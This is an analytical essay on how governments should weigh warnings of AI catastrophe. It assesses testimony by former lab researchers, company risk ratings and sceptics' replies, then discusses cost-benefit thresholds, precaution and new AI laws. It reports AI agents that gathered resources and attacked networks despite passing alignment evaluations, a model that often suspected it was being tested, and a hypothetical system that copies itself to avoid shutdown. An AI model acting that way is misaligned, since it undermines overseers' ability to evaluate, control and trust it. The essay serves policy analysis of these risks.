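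One claim is that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon was in a good position to know what his colleagues thought. Hubinger agreed, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Three people from the same company saying AI is dangerous is not much stronger evidence of danger than one saying it. Their agreement is better evidence of what people at the company believe, because each of them can at least speak for himself. It still doesn't show how common the belief is, because employees who disagreed had less reason to post. An anonymous survey of staff would settle that and also test Marks's remark about seniority.

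He also said that neither company was acting responsibly. Forlini objects that he offered no emails, no examples and no decisions that leaders had got wrong. His own explanation weakened the charge against Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about Anthropic's conduct rather than a report of it.

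Coxon made a more useful claim at the council's hearing on 5 October, saying that AI now writes most of the code at these companies "and people do not check it that carefully anymore" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). The claim is specific, comes from someone who worked there, and is easy to follow up. The council could ask each company what share of its code changes a person reviewed last month, and how that compares with a year earlier.

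The headline claim was that humanity is "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. It includes a rough probability but no date, though Coxon's posts describe how it might happen. He expected AI systems to surpass people soon, and wrote that they would be able to "hack anything", transform any field "overnight" and gain power and resources, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Some of this has support. Models have broken into well-protected test networks, and the July agents gathered resources for a trivial goal. But there is hardly any evidence that AI systems could hack "anything" or transform any field "overnight", and press accounts of the hearing give no reasoning that would lead to more than 50% rather than 5%. As it stands, the claim is alarmist by the definition at the start,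 because Coxon has stated more confidence than the evidence he has shown supports. He may have better evidence that he hasn't made public, and asking question three is a way to find out.

Coxon's motives hardly affect whether his warning is correct. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his, though he still has shares in OpenAI. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right, since people have given up everything they owned for prophecies that failed.

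Testimony from the other two former researchers at the hearing shows how detail makes a claim easier to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, testified that the agents behind the July attack had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI took days to find out what they were doing. Both statements are about events, so investigators can check them against the company's records. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", a figure with the same weakness as Coxon's. He also said that he had sent the company's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and that Google signed while its policy staff were still reviewing them. Stan (2026) notes in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Turner had already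 published an account of this in July. If the documents support that account, an official can accept it without also accepting his estimate of the chance of a takeover.

### A sceptic's reply

Gary Marcus's answer to Coxon, that nobody needs to worry about human extinction by 2030, does quite well on the first question because it specifies an outcome and a date, though no probability. It does less well on the second, since he relies largely on never having seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligence would kill everyone. That is a fair point against someone who says extinction is likely, but it is not enough to show that the risk is negligible, because people can fail to explain a real danger.

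However, other evidence supports Marcus's conclusion. RAND's researchers concluded from their own study that human extinction would be immensely difficult to cause, and hardly anyone expects AI to be able to manage without human maintainers by 2030. RAND's agreement should count because its researchers didn't rely on Marcus's argument.

Marcus is known as a critic of AI hype, so he would be embarrassed if AI systems turned out to be as powerful as their makers say. But he also thinks the industry is reckless and wants governments to regulate it, so loyalty to the companies is an unlikely explanation for his reassurance. His record on AI progress is mixed. An official could reasonably accept his claim about 2030, but should notice that it doesn't cover 2040 or a disaster that kills ten million people.

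Other replies to the warnings were weaker. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, compares Coxon with the engineer who in 2023 thought runaway self-improvement was months away. One false alarm is a reason to ask Coxon for evidence, but little reason to assume he has none. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that President Trump has called AI fears a "hoax". A hoax requires people who don't believe what they are saying, and the evidence suggests that Coxon does. Someone who thinks the fears are mistaken would do better to explain where the mistake is.

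### Two answers from companies

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low and published detailed support for that rating. Its test results showed a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it also reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. A company that only wanted to reassure people could have left that out. Anthropic had also raised an earlier risk rating after the summer's incidents, so it apparently revises its ratings in response to bad news.

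The rating does worse on the first question, because "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. It is also a favourable verdict from the company that sells the model, and the drug studies suggest giving that kind the least weight. British government testers provide some independent evidence, but it is less reassuring, because the model nearly always considered that it might be in a test. The seventh question is perhaps the most awkward for Anthropic, since drug regulators would be reluctant to rely on a trial in which nearly all the patients suspected which pill they had been given and might have changed their behaviour as a result. An official can believe the company's finding that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of test environments less often than Mythos 5 did, but there is much weaker evidence that it behaves as well when it doesn't suspect a test.

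At the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", Izaguirre reports.

That criticism seems a little harsh. Admitting ignorance is better than inventing a number, and the exact figure matters less if every plausible one is higher than anyone would tolerate. Dwyer's next point, that what mattered was OpenAI's commitment to safety, was the weak one. Nobody outside a company can measure its commitment, and a reckless company would also claim to be committed.

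But Dwyer also gave the council something it could check. She said companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will be able to keep them under control. According to Nolan, OpenAI told journalists in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model. The obvious next step is for the council to ask OpenAI for the case it had made for that model by 28 August, and for the names of anyone outside the company who had read it.

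## What should a government do while the experts disagree?

A government that can't tell whether a warning is right can act on a false alarm or ignore a true warning. Guarding against one mistake tends to make the other more likely, so the government needs a rough idea of how much harm each would do.

### What the two mistakes cost

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it."

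The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before the government suspended the programme that December because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. Doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation.

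Ignoring a true warning can do far more harm. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and asbestos diseases still kill thousands of people there every year.

Acting on a false alarm about AI could delay new medicines or leave a few companies in control of the most capable systems. Ignoring a true warning could kill millions of people or even cause human extinction, which would be irreversible. That difference is a reason to lean towards caution, but it isn't enough to determine how cautious a government should be.

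### How often are alarms false?

Critics of precautionary regulation often say that it produces one false alarm after another. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency, a European Union body, published in 2013. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation and checked them against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk didn't exist.

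Only four cases qualified: the swine flu programme, American cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease. The list classes 28 of the others as real risks, including acid rain, and 32 as unresolved. Governments never regulated in 11 more, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The last 13 had other complications, such as a remedy that created a new danger.

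This is good evidence that many of the critics' favourite examples were poor. But it doesn't show that 95% of warnings are true, because the sample leaves out the many warnings that regulators sensibly ignored. If all 32 unresolved cases proved harmless, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Hansen and Tickner count the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their publisher, the European Environment Agency, isn't neutral either. Its *More or less precaution?* blames "vested interests" for much of the opposition to precaution.

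Nuclear power is probably the closest precedent for halting AI. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, and critics say fear of accidents left the country burning more coal, which kills people through air pollution. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm, because there was no formal ban, rising costs had already reduced orders, and nobody had solved the problem of radioactive waste. They may be right, but with nuclear power excluded, their four cases provide very little evidence about the harm from stopping a major technology by mistake.

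### When is a measure worth its cost?

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L and has probability p. A measure that cuts the probability by a fraction r prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. If the measure costs C, it is worth taking when

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. The formula also works for a measure that reduces the damage instead of the probability, as Ford's vaccine would have done. Ford asked Congress for $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have halved the cost of a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its price as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above about 7%, ignoring side effects. Ford may therefore have made a reasonable decision, even though the alarm was false.

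The table applies the formula to three invented AI policies. American government agencies value a saved life at roughly $10 million or more, so a loss of $10 trillion corresponds to about a million deaths.

| Measure | Cost | Cut in risk | Break-even if the loss is $10 trillion | Break-even if the loss is $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring companies to report incidents | $0.5 billion | 10% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
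| Programme to protect power grids, hospitals and laboratories | $100 billion | 25% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Pause in AI development | $2 trillion | 50% | 40% | 0.4% |

One official might put the risk at 0.12% and another at 20%, the median answers of the sceptics and the worried participants at the end of the eight-week study. If the loss would be $10 trillion, both should accept the reporting rule and reject the pause. They would disagree only about the $100 billion programme, although their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

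If the loss were a hundred times larger, both officials should also accept the $100 billion programme. Neither would have changed their estimate of the probability, but they would now disagree about the pause, which breaks even at a 0.4% chance of catastrophe.

The study's participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, so they would presumably have given higher figures for a disaster that killed a million people. How much a measure would reduce the risk is also as hard to estimate as the risk itself. If companies abroad carried on and a pause reduced the risk by only 10%, its break-even probability for the $10 trillion loss would be 200%, so no level of risk could justify it. Measures also overlap. Once the first two were in place, a pause would have less risk left to remove, and its break-even probability would rise from 40% to about 59%.

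In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such calculations for AI at all. They argue that nobody can reliably estimate the effects of these policies, or even be sure whether some of them would reduce the danger, and that the harm of restricting people's freedom on disputed grounds is hard to quantify. These are good reasons for officials not to decide by formula, but the formula can still help two officials find out whether they disagree about the danger, the policy's effect or its downsides.

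### Can a tiny chance of disaster justify anything?

A larger loss lowers the break-even probability, and the formula sets no limit on how far. Suppose an official counts 10 trillion possible future people, again valuing each at $10 million. The $2 trillion pause would then be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 25 million.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up on earth. By the same logic, anyone who described a terrible enough disaster could demand any sacrifice to prevent it.

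One reply is that the probabilities in the AI dispute are not that small. The Netherlands builds its most important sea defences to withstand a storm with about a 1% chance of occurring in a century. The sceptics' 0.12% is lower, but it concerns a far worse event. This reply works for people who can defend an estimate of that size, but not for someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and still wants a ban.

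Officials could also cap the loss they count. With a cap of $1,000 trillion, the pause would never be worth taking below 0.4%. But they would then be treating the deaths of 100 million people as just as bad as the death of everyone.

Ignoring every probability below 1 in a million has a different drawback. A government that did this would ignore a thousand separate dangers that each had a 1 in 2 million chance, even though the chance that at least one would happen is about 1 in 2,000.

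A better reason for restraint is that the proposed remedy also carries a tiny probability of catastrophe. A pause might conceivably cause extinction by delaying an AI system that would have stopped a plague, or by letting a more reckless country take the lead. If the loss is large enough, the calculation depends entirely on which of the two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody knows. Officials can reasonably give such a calculation little weight until someone produces evidence that one of them is larger.

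### Why not wait for better evidence?

Waiting for more evidence about AI is risky because the evidence often arrives no faster than the danger. This creates the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. They note that the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years.

Several causes of the disagreement won't disappear with time. Companies don't share much of what they know about their training data and internal tests, and have systems more capable than the ones they sell. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outside scientists can't repeat the work.

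Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but a government can ease the dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence, which usually costs much less than restricting what they build. Suppose an official thinks the risk of the $10 trillion disaster is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%. The average is about 10%, so the $100 billion programme looks worthwhile. But if the true figure is 0.12%, the programme will waste about $97 billion. A reporting rule that revealed the true figure before the programme began would have a 50% chance of preventing that waste, so the information would be worth nearly $50 billion. No real rule would be so informative, but one that cost $0.5 billion would break even if it provided about 1% of that benefit.

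### Measures that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing for shocks so that they do less harm. Much of this is what they call "no regret" policies, which should help however AI turns out. Governments can hire technical experts, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and help those who defend computer networks adopt AI. They can also protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.

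This strategy has the best chance of winning support from both camps. Many of its measures, like the reporting rule in the table, are worth having even if catastrophe is very unlikely. Brookings' advice to continue research on the misalignment of existing models also fits this strategy, because that research would improve ordinary products and might provide clues about more capable models.

However, a measure can be worth adopting at any level of risk and still be inadequate if the risk is high. For example, a rule that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth leaves a risk of 18%. Resilience is also of little use against extinction, because no one would be left to recover. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on probabilities similarly asked whether governments should also make sure that their policies would help if the risk was high.

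Some resilience policies could make matters worse. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models because they keep power from concentrating in a few hands, but admit that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make control easier but would concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any compromise on this could satisfy both camps. They would cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course.

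### Acting before proof

Under the *precautionary principle*, a government shouldn't delay measures against serious harm just because the evidence is incomplete. The principle's best-known success is the 1987 agreement between governments to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They agreed before scientists had firmly established that these gases were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), which cite United Nations figures, the agreement prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

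Precaution is harder to apply when the remedy is dangerous too. In the 1970s American regulators learned that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meats, can form chemicals in the body that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no known substitute did everything they did. The government lowered the permitted amount in bacon instead of banning nitrites, and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the reaction. The industry eventually cut the nitrite left in cured meat to about a fifth of its former level without losing the protection against botulism.

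An AI pause might carry its own dangers, so officials should look for a middle course first. For example, they might require secure test networks and outside inspection while letting companies continue their research. These measures might not be enough if the worst warnings are right, but the government would know more about whether companies could keep their systems under control.

In 1976 one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea. Stockpiling would have prevented most of the vaccine's side effects, but its opponents reasonably objected that if an epidemic came, many people might catch the flu before the vaccine reached them.

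### Rules that wait for a warning sign

A government could do something similar with AI by deciding now how it will respond to particular warning signs. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing those signs. Experts first list the milestones that AI would have to pass before some major change, then draw a map with arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. A milestone is a "canary", named after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous air, if it has many outgoing arrows or lies on the only route to something important.

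One of the paper's examples is the danger that people will use AI to manipulate elections. Researchers would ask people who run online political campaigns what is holding them back. If the campaigners said that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a machine, progress towards AI that can converse convincingly as a human would be a warning sign. Such a sign might give a legislature little time, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the year after the paper.

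Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that progress could be very rapid after a canary, and that the maps will contain errors. They recommend a fairly low threshold for what counts as a warning, because monitoring something harmless is a smaller mistake than missing something dangerous. That reasoning is sound for monitoring, but a sign that triggers a $2 trillion pause should meet a much higher standard.

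Conditional rules are attractive because people can agree on them without agreeing on the risk. Suppose a law imposed the pause if independent testers found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A sceptic who sees only a 1% chance of this would expect the law to cost about $20 billion on average, not $2 trillion. A worried official would get the pause in many of the situations where it was most needed, so each might think they had got the better deal.

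The rule would fail if the testers missed the sign, and models that can tell they are being tested make this more likely. Someone independent also has to judge whether the sign has appeared. Many AI companies already have "if-then" commitments to add safeguards when their models reach certain abilities, and their pacing proposals rely on similar limits. But according to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

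### What the laws already require

American states have mostly chosen measures that are useful at any level of risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as an attempt to turn earlier recommendations into law.

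The law defines "catastrophic" much more broadly than most people do when they discuss AI catastrophe. A California Assembly analysis gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Legislators could therefore support the law without expecting AI to kill millions.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is a crude warning sign, since models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers. A threshold based on training doesn't count that additional computing power.

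New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits should make the published frameworks more credible, because an outsider will check whether the company follows them.

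The European Union's AI Act goes further towards precaution. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face, the same outlet reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

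None of the four laws seems to tie a specific warning sign to an automatic pause. Their reporting deadlines also depend on companies noticing what has happened, which in one of Anthropic's incidents took about seven months.
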